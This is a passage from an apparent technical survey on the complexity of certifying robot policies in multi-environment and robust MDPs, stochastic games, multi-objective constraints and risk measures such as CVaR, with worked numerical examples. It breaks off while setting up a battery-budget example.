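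Raskin and Sankur, who introduced the model in 2014, showed that several problems that are undecidable for POMDPs are decidable for multi-environment MDPs. Van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges proved in 2023 that deciding whether one policy reaches a target almost surely in every environment is PSPACE-complete, while the same problem for POMDPs is EXPTIME-complete. At any time, the agent knows its current state and the set of environments it has not yet ruled out. This set can only shrink, so with k environments it changes at most k − 1 times in any run. An algorithm can therefore work through the possible sets recursively while storing only a few at a time. Winning policies may still need exponential memory.

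For other objectives, a prior over the environments turns the list into one POMDP whose hidden state includes the environment. If there is no prior but the agent may randomise, then by the minimax theorem its best worst-case result over all environments equals its best expected result under the least favourable prior. In the two-door example, each floor is wet with probability 1/2 under this prior, and either door is safe with probability 0.55.

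The minimax argument also gives an algorithm for reachability. A multi-environment MDP with a prior over its environments is a posterior-deterministic POMDP, and Fijalkow and colleagues' algorithm can approximate the reachability values of such POMDPs. A small change in the prior changes the value only slightly. For two environments, solving the POMDP for 51 evenly spaced priors and taking the lowest value therefore gives the worst-case value to within 0.01, plus the error of the individual solutions.

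Brice and colleagues (2026) and Bovy and colleagues (2026) study multi-environment POMDPs, in which the agent sees neither the environment nor the state. With only one possible environment, the model is an ordinary POMDP, so the undecidability results for infinite horizons carry over, as does PSPACE-hardness for a finite horizon written in unary. In that finite case, the problem stays in PSPACE under worst-case uncertainty about the environment if the agent may randomise. The least favourable prior over environments solves a linear program whose coefficients have polynomially many digits, so the prior can also be written with polynomially many digits. An algorithm can try each prior of that length in turn and solve the resulting POMDP in polynomial memory. This argument fails for deterministic policies because the minimax theorem no longer applies.

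A guarantee that holds for every environment on a list need not hold for the environments in between. Suppose an accident happens when a coin lands heads and then tails, and the list contains two environments, in which the probability of heads is 0.1 and 0.9. The probability of an accident is 0.09 in both, so the system meets a limit of 0.1. If the true probability of heads is 0.5, the probability of an accident is 0.25. To cover such cases, the certifier has to treat the probability of heads as a parameter with a range.

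## Complexity results for environments that act as opponents

A robust MDP assumes the worst transition probabilities within given sets. Game models extend this to anything in the environment that makes choices, such as a person who blocks a corridor or an attacker who tampers with a sensor. When the agent and opponent both see the state, checking a given policy still takes polynomial time, but nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the highest probability of success the agent can guarantee. When they see different things, most questions about probabilities become undecidable.

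### A gamble and a passage

A simple stochastic game is a reachability game on a finite graph. In some states the agent picks the next state, in others the opponent does, and in the rest the next state is random, with known probabilities. Both players see the current state. The agent maximises the probability of reaching the target, and the opponent minimises it. An MDP is the special case in which the opponent never moves.

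Suppose a robot can try to reach its charger in two ways. It can take a gamble that succeeds with probability 0.5, or a passage to a point where the environment picks one of two routes, which succeed with probability 0.8 and 0.4. If the environment is an opponent, it picks the worse route, so the passage succeeds with probability min(0.8, 0.4) = 0.4. The robot should therefore gamble, and the value of the game is max(0.5, 0.4) = 0.5. If a fair coin picks the route instead, the passage succeeds with probability 0.6 and the robot should take it.

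A certifier who models the environment as a coin can correctly prove that the passage meets a requirement of 0.55 under that model. But if a person who wants to keep the robot away from its charger picks the route, the certified policy succeeds with probability 0.4, which is worse than the gamble the certifier would have rejected. By modeling the environment as an opponent in a game, the certifier can guarantee a success probability of only 0.4, but this guarantee holds no matter who or what picks the route.

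### Short certificates for both answers

Anne Condon showed in 1992 that the threshold problem for simple stochastic games is in both NP and coNP. The proof relies on a fact that Berthon, Katoen and Zhou (2025), in *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games*, also use: both players have optimal policies that are memoryless and deterministic. Neither player loses anything by announcing such a policy in advance. Each answer to "is the value at least λ?" therefore has a short certificate:

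- For "yes", the certificate is a policy for the agent. Fixing it leaves an MDP in which only the opponent chooses, and a graph search and a linear program give the lowest probability of reaching the target. The checker confirms that this is at least λ.
- For "no", the certificate is a policy for the opponent. Fixing it leaves an MDP for the agent, and the checker confirms that the highest probability is below λ.

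In the example, the gamble certifies that the value is at least 0.5. The opponent's choice of the 0.4 route certifies that the value is below 0.55, because the robot can then get at most 0.5.

If a problem in coNP were NP-complete, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. These games are therefore probably easier to solve than NP-hard problems such as finding a small POMDP controller.

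A certifier of a trained agent also needs to check the "yes" certificate. If the agent's policy is a finite-state controller, combining it with the game gives an MDP for the opponent, with one state for each pair of a game state and a memory node. The linear program gives a bound that holds even against opponents that remember the whole run and randomise.

### Searching for the best policy

The linear program for MDPs doesn't work for games. In the example, it would contain x_start ≥ 0.5 and x_start ≥ x_passage for the robot's choices, and x_passage ≤ 0.8 and x_passage ≤ 0.4 for the opponent's. Minimising the sum of the variables gives x_passage = 0, and maximising it gives x_start = 1. In the correct solution, at least one of each state's inequalities holds with equality, and linear constraints can't express that condition.

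Strategy iteration, the game version of policy iteration, starts with any memoryless policy for the agent and computes the opponent's best reply by solving an MDP. It then switches to actions that look better against that reply, and repeats. A robot that starts with the passage gets 0.4, then switches to the gamble, which gives 0.5. With a fixed discount factor, strategy iteration takes polynomial time for games, as it does for MDPs. Without a fixed discount factor, some variants can take exponentially many rounds, as Friedmann proved for parity games.

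Randomness gives a better guarantee. Zwick (2026), in *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games*, analyses an algorithm that works as follows:

1. Start with any policy for one player, and remove a random action that the policy doesn't use.
2. Solve the smaller game in the same way.
3. If the removed action can't improve the resulting policy, that policy is optimal for the whole game.
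4. Otherwise, switch to the removed action and start again on the whole game from the improved policy.

If the player has n states with two actions each, the expected number of switches is at most e^(2√n). For n = 100 that is about 485 million, compared with 2^100 (about 10^30) possible policies. With three actions per state, the bound is e^(2√(2n)), about 2 × 10^12 for 100 states.

Earlier analyses of this algorithm treated a game as a general optimisation problem with n variables and m constraints, where m is the total number of actions. Zwick uses the fact that every action belongs to one state and every policy uses exactly one action per state. As actions drop out, some states have only one action left, and the game effectively gets smaller. When m grows in proportion to n, this lowers the exponent in the running-time bound from order √(n log n) to order √n. Hansen and Zwick had reached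 the same order in 2015 with a much more complicated algorithm.

Zwick calls it a major open problem whether any of these games can be solved in polynomial time. Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026) say the same about games without chance moves in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*. They help explain why strategy iteration is fast on those games in practice by showing that variants of it take polynomial time on average, on any game graph, when every reward is randomly perturbed by a small amount. A 2023 lower bound rules out the same explanation for games with chance moves, since policy iteration can take more than polynomial time even on randomly perturbed MDPs.

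### Parity objectives in games

In a stochastic parity game, the agent has to satisfy a parity objective, such as returning to its charger infinitely often while falling only finitely often. LTL requirements translate into such games through a deterministic automaton, as they do for MDPs. Previously known reductions to simple stochastic games went through one or two other kinds of game, and Berthon and colleagues give a direct reduction.

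The reduction replaces the priorities with two end states, one winning and one losing. Each move into a state that had an even priority now has a small chance of ending the run in the winning state, or in the losing state if the priority was odd. The chance is larger for priorities that override others.

In the original game, the agent loses a run that alternates forever between the charger (priority 2) and the stairs (priority 3, which overrides 2). Suppose instead that each visit to the charger ends the run as a win with probability 0.0001, and each visit to the stairs ends it as a loss with probability 0.01. The agent then loses with probability about 0.99. Increasing the ratio of the second probability to the first brings this closer to 1.

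The chances must also be small enough that a run rarely ends before settling into its final loop. The values of two memoryless policies in the same game are either equal or differ by at least some minimum amount, so a small enough distortion can't put a worse policy ahead of the best one. Any optimal policy for the new game is then optimal for the original game, and solving the Markov chain it induces in the original game gives its exact value.

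The probabilities have polynomially many digits, so the reduction takes polynomial time, but Berthon and colleagues think it is unlikely to be very efficient in practice because the numbers are so extreme. Its main use is theoretical, because a fast algorithm for simple stochastic games would also give a fast one for games with parity objectives.

### Robust models are games

A robust MDP is equivalent to a game in which nature's worst-case choices are the opponent's moves. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, prove this equivalence in both directions for reachability, safety and other parity objectives, and Latha and colleagues prove it for rewards. Both results assume (s, a)-rectangular uncertainty sets that are polytopes with their vertices listed in the input.

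The reduction turns a robust model into a game by splitting each step in two. When the agent chooses action a in state s, the game moves to a new state (s, a), where the opponent picks a corner of the uncertainty set. That corner gives the distribution of the next state.

For example, the interval bounds for creeping past the stairwell give an uncertainty set with four corners:

| Opponent's move | Charger | Stairs | Still at the start | Success if the robot keeps creeping |
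|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.857 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.971 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.978 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.900 |

The opponent picks the first, which gives the same worst case as robust value iteration. It can produce every other distribution in the set by randomising over the corners, so in the game it has all of nature's choices.

The game has twice as many steps as the original, so rewards need rescaling. The average reward per step halves. A discount factor of 0.81 becomes 0.9 for each half-step, and the game's value is 0.9 times the original value.

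In the other direction, each opponent state becomes a state where the agent has a single dummy action and nature's uncertainty set has one corner for each move of the opponent. Every other uncertainty set contains one distribution. The dummy action is there because an opponent sees where the agent's move has led before it replies, whereas nature in a robust model chooses as soon as the agent acts. In the passage example, the robot first enters the passage and then takes the dummy action "continue", and nature picks a success probability between 0.4 and 0.8.

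A polynomial-time algorithm for robust MDPs with total or average reward would also solve simple stochastic games in polynomial time. The same holds for discounted reward if the discount factor is part of the input. This reduction is stronger evidence that robust MDPs are hard than the earlier reduction from parity games without chance moves, because those parity games can be solved in n^O(log n) steps and no comparable bound is known for simple stochastic games.

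Algorithms and complexity-class membership results for games also apply to robust models, and vice versa. For instance, the threshold problem for robust MDPs with average or discounted reward is in NP and coNP, and Zwick's algorithm applies to these MDPs. But translating between the two is efficient only when the uncertainty sets have few corners, so it doesn't suit interval models in which an action has many possible next states.

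### When the players see different things

In a robust POMDP the agent sees only observations, and nature may be limited in the same way, so the equivalent games have partial observation for one or both players. The table shows the complexity results from Latha and colleagues' paper on ω-regular objectives, which takes its results for games from a 2013 survey by Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger.

| Question | Both see the state | Only the agent's view is partial | Both views are partial |
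|---|---|---|---|
| Almost-sure safety | Linear time | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Almost-sure reachability | Linear time | EXPTIME-complete | Listed as open |
| Almost-sure Büchi | Quadratic time | EXPTIME-complete | Listed as open |
| Almost-sure co-Büchi | Quadratic time | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Limit-sure reachability | Linear time | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Reachability or safety with a given probability | NP and coNP | Undecidable | Undecidable |

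The undecidable entries follow from the results for POMDPs, which are games whose opponent has no choices. The policies in this table depend only on past observations, so an agent that randomises doesn't remember which action it took unless the next observation reveals it.

A stricter question is whether the agent succeeds on every possible run, including those with probability zero. Chance then acts as a second opponent, so the probabilities don't matter. This problem is EXPTIME-complete for all the objectives in the table when the agent has partial observation, regardless of what nature observes.

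Limiting the number of steps makes the problem easier here, as it does for POMDPs. Latha and colleagues show that the threshold problem for reward over N steps is decidable even when the agent and the environment each observe only part of the state, because it translates into a statement about real numbers of the form "there are probabilities for the agent such that, for all probabilities for the environment, this polynomial inequality holds". The problem is PSPACE-hard, and its exact complexity is open. They also show that discounted values can be approximated to any precision.

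An opponent with a partial view may be much weaker than one that sees everything. Suppose a robot picks one of two doors, a guard locks one, and the robot tries again if its door is locked. A guard who sees the choice can keep the robot out forever. If the guard has to lock a door without seeing the choice, a robot that flips a fair coin gets through with probability 1/2 on each attempt, and so almost surely gets through eventually. The robot has to randomise because the worst-case guard knows its policy and would predict every choice of a deterministic one.

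A robust POMDP doesn't capture this advantage, because nature chooses a distribution for every hidden state at once, even for states it can't tell apart. It can therefore lock both doors without knowing where the robot is. In an ordinary game, a player must act the same way in all states it can't tell apart, so the equivalent games let the opponent name a separate move for each hidden state. Both papers translate these into ordinary games by making the opponent name its move for each of the states it can't tell apart in turn, and only the move for the true state takes effect.

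For ordinary games, fixing the agent's policy no longer makes verification decidable. Once the robot's controller is fixed, a guard with a partial view faces a POMDP. The guard's highest probability of making the robot fall is a POMDP reachability value, which no algorithm can approximate in general. A certifier can avoid this problem by assuming the opponent sees everything, including the controller's memory. The linear program then gives an upper bound on the risk in polynomial time, but the bound can be far too high, as with the two doors.

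### How hostile is the environment?

In a simple stochastic game, the opponent knows the agent's policy, sees the state, plays perfectly and tries only to make the agent fail. This is a reasonable model of an attacker who can study the agent and wait for a weak moment, but it is often too pessimistic for pedestrians, weather or other robots.

Suppose a delivery robot passes 20 crossings, and the risk of an accident at each is 0.0001 if people keep clear and 0.001 if someone steps out. If the model treats people as an opponent, someone steps out at every crossing and the total risk is about 0.02, which exceeds a limit of 0.01. If someone steps out at only one crossing in ten, the total risk is about 0.004. Unlike the 0.02 bound, which holds however people behave, this estimate depends on the one-in-ten rate, so the certifier needs data to justify it.

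An intermediate model limits the opponent inside the game. If the certifier assumes that people step out at no more than five of the 20 crossings, it can add a counter with six values to the state. The result is still a simple stochastic game, at most six times as large, and the total risk is at most 0.0065. The proof depends on the limit of five but not on which crossings are affected.

Another intermediate model leaves it to chance who controls each decision. Bahmani, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Games with Randomised Control*, give an example that fits a robot at a junction between two rooms. From either room, it can reach the charger or return to the junction. A fair coin decides whether the robot or an opponent controls each of the three places, and the timing of the toss matters:

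| When the coin decides | Probability of reaching the charger | Complexity for reachability |
|---|---|---|
| At every visit | 1 | Threshold problem in NP and coNP |
| At the first visit, for good | 5/8 | Threshold problem PSPACE-complete |
| Before the start, for all places | 1/2 | Computing the probability is #P-complete |

#P is the class of counting problems, such as counting the solutions of a logical formula. In the last case, the opponent knows which rooms it controls when it picks a direction at the junction, so it does better than when the rooms' coins are tossed later. A certifier who accepts statistical evidence can still estimate the probability efficiently by repeatedly drawing an assignment of control at random and using graph search to solve the resulting game, which has no chance moves.

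Other agents may also have goals of their own. A second robot on its way to a shelf may block the corridor, but only when that gets it to the shelf sooner. Brice's *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2025) studies rational verification, which checks a policy only against responses in which no other agent could gain by deviating. Such responses don't always exist, so for games with average rewards, Brice requires the policy to meet its specification against every response that is as close to rational as possible. Brice proves that this check is P^NP-complete, where P^NP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it can consult a solver for NP problems.

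Under this weaker requirement, the certifier must know what the other agents want, and a policy that passes may still fail against a faulty or malicious agent. If a game includes chance moves and players may randomise to maximise their expected payoff, no algorithm can decide whether the game has an equilibrium that gives each player a payoff within a specified range.

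## Complexity results for several requirements at once

A robot usually has to meet several requirements with one policy. Suppose it makes a single choice between two actions, after which its run ends:

| Action | Reaches the goal | Crashes | Stops without doing either |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

A robot must reach its goal with probability at least 0.65 and crash with probability at most 0.13. Action A meets the goal requirement and action B meets the crash requirement, so a verifier that checks each requirement separately will find a policy that meets it. Neither action meets both requirements, but a policy that picks each action with probability 0.5 does, because it reaches the goal with probability 0.65 and crashes with probability 0.125. If the crash limit were 0.12, no policy would meet both requirements, because the robot would have to pick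 A with probability at least 0.5 to reach the goal often enough and at most 0.47 to crash rarely enough.

Separate results cannot be combined here, because each concerns a different policy, unless a certifier checks one given policy or proves each requirement for all policies.

### Counting visits

The linear program for a single reachability requirement computes the best probability from each state. It can't handle two requirements, because the best policy for one may be bad for the other. A different linear program describes the policy itself. Its unknowns y(s, a) are the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, and together they form the policy's occupation measure. Under any policy, the agent leaves a state as often as it enters it or starts there. If α(s) is the probability of starting in s, then for every state s in which the run continues,

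Σ_a y(s, a) = α(s) + Σ_s′,a′ T(s | s′, a′) · y(s′, a′), with y(s, a) ≥ 0.

If the run ends on reaching a target, the probability of reaching it equals the expected number of arrivals there, which is linear in y. The expected total reward, Σ_s,a R(s, a) · y(s, a), is also linear in y. Each requirement therefore adds one inequality. Researchers in applied probability call an MDP with such requirements a constrained MDP.

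Take the robot that can dash past the stairwell (charger 0.9, stairs 0.1) or creep (charger 0.38, stairs 0.02, still at the start 0.6). It must now reach the charger with probability at least 0.93 and take at most 1.9 steps on average. The linear program is

y_dash + y_creep = 1 + 0.6 · y_creep,

0.9 · y_dash + 0.38 · y_creep ≥ 0.93,

y_dash + y_creep ≤ 1.9.

Its only solution is y_dash = 0.4 and y_creep = 1.5. Dividing each value by their total gives the policy, which dashes with probability 0.4/1.9, about 0.21, at every step and otherwise creeps.

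*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) proves that, for several reachability requirements, if any policy meets all the bounds, even one with unlimited memory, then the linear program has a solution and some memoryless randomised policy meets them too. The probabilities that memoryless policies can achieve form a convex set. If some other policy achieved a point outside this set, there would be a weight for each target such that this policy had a higher weighted sum of probabilities than every memoryless policy. This is impossible because maximising a weighted sum is a single-reward problem, and some memoryless policy is always optimal for a reward of this kind.

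An agent that waits forever has infinite visit counts, so Etessami and colleagues begin the proof by removing the states from which no target is reachable and showing that policies that never reach a target are not needed. Discounted rewards avoid this problem because discounted visit counts are always finite.

A choice of weights can also prove that requirements conflict. In the example with actions A and B, if the goal probability has weight 1 and the crash probability has weight −2, both actions score 0.4, and so does every policy. A policy with a goal probability of at least 0.65 and a crash probability of at most 0.12 would score at least 0.41, so no policy meets both bounds.

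### Several LTL requirements

For k requirements in LTL, each with its own probability bound, the algorithm of Etessami and colleagues reduces the problem to reachability:

1. Build the product of the MDP with one automaton for each requirement.
2. For each subset of the requirements, find the product states from which some policy meets all of them with probability 1.
3. In those states, add an action that ends the run in a new end state for that subset.
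4. Solve the linear program, counting a requirement as met in every end state whose subset contains it.

In the real system the agent doesn't stop at step 3. It switches to the policy that meets the chosen subset for certain.

The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP. It can be exponential in k, because there are 2^k subsets and the sizes of the automata multiply. It is doubly exponential in the combined length of the formulas, the same upper bound as for a single LTL formula. The method also handles strict bounds, upper bounds and combinations with "or" and "not", although these may require exponentially many linear programs. A PCTL formula without nested probability bounds is a query of this kind, so finding a policy for a PCTL formula is undecidable only when nested bounds are allowed.

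A policy that must meet several requirements at once may need both memory and randomisation. Suppose a robot at one charger can stay or go through a one-way door to a second charger, and must have a positive probability of using each charger infinitely often. A deterministic policy either leaves at some point or never does, so it meets only one requirement. A memoryless policy also fails, because if it has any positive probability of leaving on each visit, the robot will eventually leave with probability 1. The robot can meet both requirements by flipping a coin on its first visit to decide whether to leave, and remembering the result.

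Plain reachability also becomes harder if the run continues after the agent reaches a target. A robot that has to visit 20 rooms, with a probability bound for each, may have to remember which ones it has already visited, and there are about a million possible sets. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) reports that this problem is PSPACE-hard when the number of targets is part of the input, but solvable in polynomial time for any fixed number of targets. When every target ends the run, the problem is solvable in time polynomial in both the size of the MDP and the number of targets.

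### The Pareto curve

A designer who has not yet fixed the bounds may want to see which combinations are possible. The Pareto curve is the set of achievable points where no policy can improve one objective without worsening another. For actions A and B, it is the line segment between their two points, along which each 0.01 increase in goal probability raises crash probability by 0.005.

For several reachability objectives, the Pareto curve is made of flat pieces that meet at corners. Each corner maximises some weighted sum of the objectives, so a deterministic memoryless policy achieves it. Etessami and colleagues construct MDPs with n states and only two reachability objectives whose curves have at least n^(c · log n) corners, for some constant c > 0. This number grows faster than any polynomial in n, so no algorithm can list all the corners in polynomial time.

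The construction starts from known graphs in which routes trade off two quantities, say time and money, and the trade-off curve has that many corners. The agent moves through the graph layer by layer. After each move, the run continues with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends in a red state, a blue state or a dead end. Quicker edges give a higher chance of red, and cheaper edges a higher chance of blue. These chances double from one layer to the next, which offsets the halved probability of getting that far. The probability of ending in red is therefore a constant minus a multiple of the route's total time, and the probability of ending in blue is a constant minus a multiple of its total price. Every corner of the trade-off between time and money thus becomes a corner of the Pareto curve.

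Approximating the curve is much easier. An ε-approximate curve is a set of achievable points such that, for every achievable point, some point in the set comes within a factor of 1 + ε of it in every objective. With two objectives, an algorithm can maximise the second by linear programming subject to a lower bound on the first, then repeat this with bounds spaced by a factor of 1 + ε. For ε = 0.01 and probabilities between 0.01 and 1, this takes about 460 linear programs. The number of programs is polynomial in 1/ε and in the size of the MDP, but in this example each further objective multiplies it by about 460.

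*Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) avoids large linear programs by using value iteration to maximise weighted sums of the objectives. In an example from Etessami and colleagues, an agent can reach two rooms, and its three actions reach them with probabilities (0.6, 0), (0, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5). Maximising each room's probability separately finds the first two points on the Pareto curve. With weights 4 and 3, every point on the line between them has a sum of 2.4, but maximising this sum finds the third point, which has a sum of 3.5. The segments joining the third point to the other two are then tested with weights that give equal sums at both ends, 3 and 5 for the segment to the second point and 5 and 1 for the segment to the first. Neither test finds a better point, so solving five single-objective problems gives the whole curve.

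If the program stops early, the points found so far are all achievable, and the maximised sums limit how far the true curve can lie beyond them. Forejt and colleagues report that their method ran up to 150 times faster than linear programming on their benchmarks and that it can handle models more than ten times as large.

### Deterministic policies

A designer may not want an agent that randomises its actions. Delgrange and colleagues point out that randomisation makes behaviour hard to reproduce and debug, and *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of medical treatment, where choosing at random may be inappropriate.

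Delgrange and colleagues prove that finding a deterministic memoryless policy that meets several bounds is NP-complete, even for two reachability objectives. Suppose chance sends a robot into one of four rooms with probabilities 3/21, 5/21, 6/21 and 7/21, and in each room it chooses between the charger and the depot. It must reach the charger with probability at least 10/21 and the depot with probability at least 11/21. These bounds add up to 1, so the robot must meet both exactly. A deterministic policy must therefore send it to the charger from rooms whose numerators add up to 10, here 3 and 7. With many large numbers, choosing the rooms is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. A randomised policy can meet both bounds by going to the charger with probability 10/21 in every room.

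The benchmark models often have more than 10^10,000 deterministic memoryless policies. The search over them can be written as a linear program with an additional yes-or-no variable for each state and action. A commercial solver used this program to approximate the Pareto curves of models with tens of thousands of states.

Memory can partly replace randomisation. If the robot at the stairwell may take two steps on average instead of 1.9, it can creep twice and then dash, which succeeds with probability 0.932 and takes 1.96 steps on average. At a limit of 1.9, no deterministic policy meets the requirements, however much memory it has. In general, a deterministic policy may need arbitrarily large memory to match a randomised one.

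Accepting a near-optimal policy also makes the problem easier. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) proves that polynomial-time algorithms can approximate the best deterministic policy under bounds on expected cost, a question that had been open for nearly 25 years.

### Long-run averages and percentiles

An expected value can hide many bad runs, so a specification may also limit how many runs fall below a threshold. Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský (2015), in *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a download service with an expected speed of 10 Mbps that promises at least 5 Mbps to 95 per cent of connections and at least 8 Mbps to 80 per cent. They study such requirements for average reward per step, also known as mean payoff:

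| Requirement on n average rewards | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Each expected average reaches its threshold | Polynomial in the MDP and n |
| With probability at least p, all averages reach their thresholds in the same run | Polynomial in the MDP and n |
| Each average reaches its threshold with its own probability (percentile constraints) | Polynomial in the MDP, exponential in n |
| Percentile constraints together with a joint bound for the same run | Polynomial in the MDP, exponential in n; NP-hard |

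For percentile constraints, their linear program keeps separate action frequencies for each subset of thresholds that a run might reach, so its size grows with 2^n for n thresholds. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) also goes through every subset of thresholds, separately for each maximal end component.

Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the combination in the last row is NP-hard by reducing from propositional satisfiability. For a formula with p variables, the agent cycles forever through p states and sets one variable to true or false in each. For each variable, the percentile constraints require that at least half of all runs set it to true in all but a vanishing share of rounds, and that at least half set it to false in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Almost every run therefore has to settle on one value for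 each variable. The joint bound requires that, with probability at least 1/2, every clause earns a reward at least once per round on average. Some policy meets all these requirements exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

Percentile constraints limit how often bad runs occur but not how bad they are, which is what CVaR measures.

### Specifications with dozens of requirements

Verifying a trained finite-memory policy against 30 requirements takes 30 separate checks on the same induced Markov chain, so computation grows linearly with the number of requirements. If the policy passes every check, it satisfies all the requirements together.

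Finding a policy that meets 30 bounds on expected costs, or on the probabilities of reaching targets that end the run, takes one linear program with 30 additional inequalities. If the program has a solution, it has one in which the agent randomises in at most 30 states, even if the model has a million, because a corner solution has at most one additional positive unknown for each added inequality. If there is no solution, the solver can return weights like those in the example with A and B. Requirements with weight zero are not part of the conflict, so the designer knows to relax requirements with nonzero weight.

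Temporal requirements can take far more computation to verify. Thirty requirements whose automata have just two states each can multiply the model's size by 2^30, about a billion. If a robot shuts down the first time it breaks any of 30 safety rules, the model needs only 30 extra end states, but if the robot carries on, the model may have to record every combination of broken rules.

Computing a Pareto curve for 30 objectives with a fixed grid of bounds is impractical because it would require solving about 10^77 linear programs. A designer can instead set bounds on 29 objectives and optimise the remaining one with a single linear program, or examine two objectives at a time.

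Splitting the system into components can also help. Etessami and colleagues describe a rule for a component that feeds its output to another. Suppose the navigation component stays on its route with probability at least 0.99 whenever the map service is correct with probability at least 0.999, and the motor controller avoids collisions with probability at least 0.98 whenever navigation meets its bound. The whole system then avoids collisions with probability at least 0.98 whenever the map service meets its bound. Checking each component requires only a query with two requirements, to determine whether some policy satisfies the assumption but breaks the guarantee.

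These algorithms assume that the agent sees the state. In a POMDP, it is undecidable whether some policy meets even one reachability threshold. If the search is limited to randomised controllers of a fixed size, each extra reachability bound adds polynomial equations and inequalities, so the problem stays in ETR.

Separate bounds on each requirement also give only a weak guarantee that a single run meets all of them. If each of 30 requirements holds with probability 0.99, the probability that all of them hold in the same run may be as low as 0.7. To guarantee 0.99 for whole runs from separate bounds, the certifier would have to prove that each requirement holds with probability of about 0.9997. Alternatively, the certifier can join the 30 requirements into one LTL formula with a single bound, which avoids the trade-offs between policies but still involves the product of 30 automata.

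## Complexity results for risk and rare bad outcomes

Suppose one delivery robot causes 10 dollars of damage in every run, and another causes 1,000 dollars of damage in one run out of 100 and none in the rest. Both have an expected cost of 10 dollars, so a verifier that only computes expected costs can't tell them apart. A risk measure summarizes the whole distribution of costs in a single number, giving extra weight to the expensive runs.

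### Four ways to measure a tail

The value-at-risk (VaR) at level p is the smallest cost that at most a share p of runs exceed. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level p is the average cost of the worst share p of runs. If v is the VaR of the cost C, then

CVaR_p(C) = (1/p) · [ Pr(C > v) · E(C | C > v) + (p − Pr(C > v)) · v ].

Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018) explain in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* that the last term is necessary because many runs may cost exactly v, and only enough of them should count to fill the share p. For the robot with rare accidents and p = 5 per cent, v is 0. The worst 5 per cent of runs then consist of the 1 per cent of all runs that cost 1,000 and another 4 per cent that cost nothing, so their average cost is 200.

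A variance penalty adds λ times the variance to the mean, where λ is a chosen weight. Entropic risk is (1/θ) · log E[e^(θC)] for a chosen θ > 0, and the exponential makes runs with large C dominate the average.

| Measure | 10 in every run | 1,000 in 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 10 | 10 |
| VaR at 1% | 10 | 0 |
| CVaR at 1% | 10 | 1,000 |
| CVaR at 5% | 10 | 200 |
| Mean plus variance penalty, λ = 0.01 | 10 | 109 |
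| Entropic risk, θ = 0.01 | 10 | 540 |

VaR rates the robot with rare accidents as better, even if each accident has a cost of a million. The variance penalty has a different flaw, which is easier to see with rewards. With λ = 1, a 10 per cent chance of a reward of 10 has mean 1 and variance 9, so it scores 1 − 9 = −8. Declining the chance scores 0, so an agent that maximises this score turns down a possible gain that carries no risk of loss.

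### CVaR of a single payoff

CVaR takes little extra computation in weighted reachability, where each run earns one payoff that depends only on the state where it ends. Křetínský and Meggendorfer prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can then decide whether some policy in an MDP meets bounds on the expected payoff, the VaR and the CVaR together. The same holds when the payoff is the average reward per step, because a run eventually stays in one end component, and the algorithm can replace each component with the best average reward achievable in it.

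The algorithm extends the linear program for occupation measures, in which an unknown x_s gives the probability that a run ends in state s. The VaR must be one of the payoffs, so the algorithm solves one program for each distinct payoff, using that payoff as its guess for the VaR. Each program adds an unknown z_s for the part of x_s that belongs to the worst share p of runs. Here z_s equals x_s if the payoff in s is worse than the guess, lies between 0 and x_s if it equals the guess, and is 0 if it is better. The z_s must add up to p, and the CVaR bound becomes a linear inequality in them.

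In their example, action a always pays 5, and action b pays 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. A designer wants an expected payoff of at least 6 and a CVaR of at least 2 at the 5 per cent level, where the worst runs are now those with the lowest payoffs. Always choosing a gives an expected payoff of 5, which is too low. Always choosing b gives an expected payoff of 9 but a CVaR of 0. A policy that picks b with probability 1/4 and a otherwise meets both bounds. Its expected payoff is 6, and its CVaR is 2.5 because half of the worst 5 per cent of runs earn nothing and the other half earn 5.

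Randomising can also make the CVaR worse. At the 20 per cent level, a and b both have a CVaR of 5, but flipping a fair coin between them gives only 3.75, because the worst 20 per cent of runs include zeros from b and fives from a. Mixing never gives a better CVaR than the best policy in the mix, so if the CVaR bound is the only requirement, some deterministic memoryless policy is optimal.

This effect makes the problem NP-hard when runs earn several kinds of payoff, each with its own CVaR bound. A bound of 5 at the 20 per cent level forces the policy to always choose a or always choose b. Křetínský and Meggendorfer use one such choice for each variable of a logical formula, so every policy that meets these bounds corresponds to an assignment of true or false to each variable. For each clause, another bound requires some runs to reach a state representing that clause, which is possible only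 if the assignment satisfies the clause.

For weighted reachability, the problem is NP-complete, but solvable in polynomial time when the number of payoffs is fixed. For average rewards, it is NP-hard and in PSPACE. Adding VaR bounds raises the known upper bound to exponential memory. On a Markov chain, all of these questions can be answered in polynomial time, so a certifier can check a given finite-state controller against any number of such bounds.

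### When the best action depends on the budget left

Costs that add up over a run are harder to handle. Suppose a robot has 5 units of battery charge. The first leg of its trip uses 1 or 3 units with equal probability. It then chooses between a corridor that always uses 3 units and a lift that uses 1 or 6 units with equal probability.

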